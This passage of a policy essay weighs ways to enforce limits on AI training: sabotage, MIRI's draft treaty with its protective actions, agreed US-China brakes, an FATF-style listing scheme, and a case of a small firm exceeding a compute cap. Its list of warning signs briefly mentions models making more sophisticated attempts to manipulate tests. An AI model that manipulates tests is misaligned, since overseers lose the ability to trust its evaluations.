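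*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence by sabotage could escalate. If developers learn to defend their projects against hackers and insiders, the only threat left is a missile strike on buildings in a nuclear-armed country. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore most stable while AI companies have poor security, but the same weaknesses let others steal their models.

### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

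MIRI's draft also allows force, but sets a procedure for using it. A member that suspects another of a breach must notify it. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If this does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

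Any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement may also act on its own by hacking the project, seizing the chips or destroying the site. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not take territory or try to change the government, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

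MIRI chose short deadlines, hoping that members would wait for a ruling. A large hidden site could still finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP before its government had to explain anything. This would not necessarily be an emergency, since the run would probably produce a model less capable than those already in use. But the draft relaxes the last-resort rule for "time-sensitive situations", and a government that wanted to strike could describe almost any large run that way.

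The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against their own strikes, a protection smaller members lack.

The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments extend it to attacks that are about to happen, but training a model is hard to fit into either reading. Members could perhaps accept the risk of intervention by signing, but the draft also permits action against countries that never signed.

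Precedents for using force include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Those attacks hit large facilities that foreign intelligence services had watched for years. An AI project, by contrast, could move its model to another country during the five days allowed for answering a complaint.

### Agreed brakes, and who would press them

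In September 2026 Wagman proposed that the United States and China agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps would slow or stop when those signs appeared, instead of negotiating a general speed for AI. Neither side would have to trust the other or share its values. They would need only to agree on which catastrophes to avoid, and to make cheating easy enough to detect, with serious enough consequences, that each side would be better off complying.

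Her possible warning signs include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

A pause has to take effect before a model reaches the dangerous ability. Some of the warning signs are visible only inside a company, so the company would have to pause first. Its embedded evaluators could confirm the signs, and its government would need the legal power to order a pause if the company refused. A foreign government could only ask for a pause, check the response, and restrict trade or chip supply if the company did not pause.

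No international body has the power to order a pause. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for a body to monitor AI safety. Monitoring would help confirm warning signs, but the US government still resists international rules.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and whose risk group Wagman chaired, could be another model. Its members, including the United States and China, review each other's laws and enforcement, and the organisation publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business with those countries more cautiously. An AI version could list countries that failed to apply agreed brakes, and chip suppliers and cloud companies could respond as banks do. This would work much better on countries that buy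 chips than on the United States, which controls much of the supply.

Governments could also agree that a warning sign would automatically trigger a pause unless both countries agreed to continue. Neither would then have to accuse the other before a pause began. False alarms would cause some pauses, and companies would have a reason to keep warning signs out of their records, so outside checks would still be necessary.

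### A small violator

The weaknesses of each response are easiest to see in a case that involves no hostile government. Suppose that MIRI's limits are in force and a software company in a small member state owns 64 undeclared H100s, which cost about $2 million at 2025 prices. The company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further to make a better office assistant. After 45 days, the run passes 10^23 FLOP, the limit for training an existing model. The computing has cost about $140,000 at the rental price assumed earlier, and the chips use less power than many supermarkets. The government finds out when an employee reports the company to the treaty's technical body.

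The company has broken two rules by keeping an unmonitored cluster and exceeding the training limit. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an attempt to build an office assistant could in principle justify a protective action.

The state may be liable too, because it promised to prevent such training on its territory. If it guaranteed that no such training would happen, it broke the agreement on day 45 without knowing. International courts have usually been more forgiving. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that control of territory does not by itself prove that a state knew, or should have known, about an unlawful act there. A good treaty rule would hold the state responsible if it failed to keep a chip register, check sales records, or act within a fixed time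 after a report.

| Response | Who would act | Who would bear the cost | Is it proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic penalty | The company's government | The company and its managers | Yes |
| Trade throttling | The United States or a group of states | Exporters across the country | Only if the government protects the company |
| Chip controls | States that supply chips | The company, if the order names it | Yes, but probably too late to stop the run |
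| Sabotage | A foreign intelligence agency | The company and anyone who shares its network or building | No |
| Protective action under MIRI's draft | Any member | The company, its neighbours and the state | Not while the government is cooperating |
| Agreed brakes | The company's government | The company | Yes, once someone has found the run |

The government should act before other states do. Within the five days the draft allows for an explanation, it can cut the power, secure the chips and the model, and let inspectors confirm that it has done so. Other states would have no reason to go further unless the government refused to take these steps.

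Deterring the next company is harder. If a better product is worth $5 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine has to exceed $100 million, which would bankrupt most firms of this size. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine only has to exceed $10 million. A chip register and protection for employees who report breaches would make detection more likely, so they would deter companies more effectively than a harsher penalty.

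Foreign chip controls would target the company responsible, but they would act slowly. The United States took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed after its investigation began, while this company needed 45 days to train its model. The company could also keep using the 64 chips it already had. Restricting the whole country's trade over a $140,000 training run would punish people with no connection to the company.

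Agreed brakes would not have prevented the breach either, because the warning signs are suited to the largest developers, whose work is already partly visible. A company of this size has no embedded evaluators, and 64 chips would not show up as an unusual increase in anyone's use of compute.

If the company had published its model on day 46, governments could not have recovered it. They could only have punished the company and prepared for what people might do with the model. That may be acceptable if the model is an office assistant. But if the compute requirement keeps falling sixfold a year, in two years the same 64 chips could do in 45 days what would now take them more than four years. Missiles would be no better suited to finding or stopping those chips than they are now, and governments would have much less reason to ignore them.
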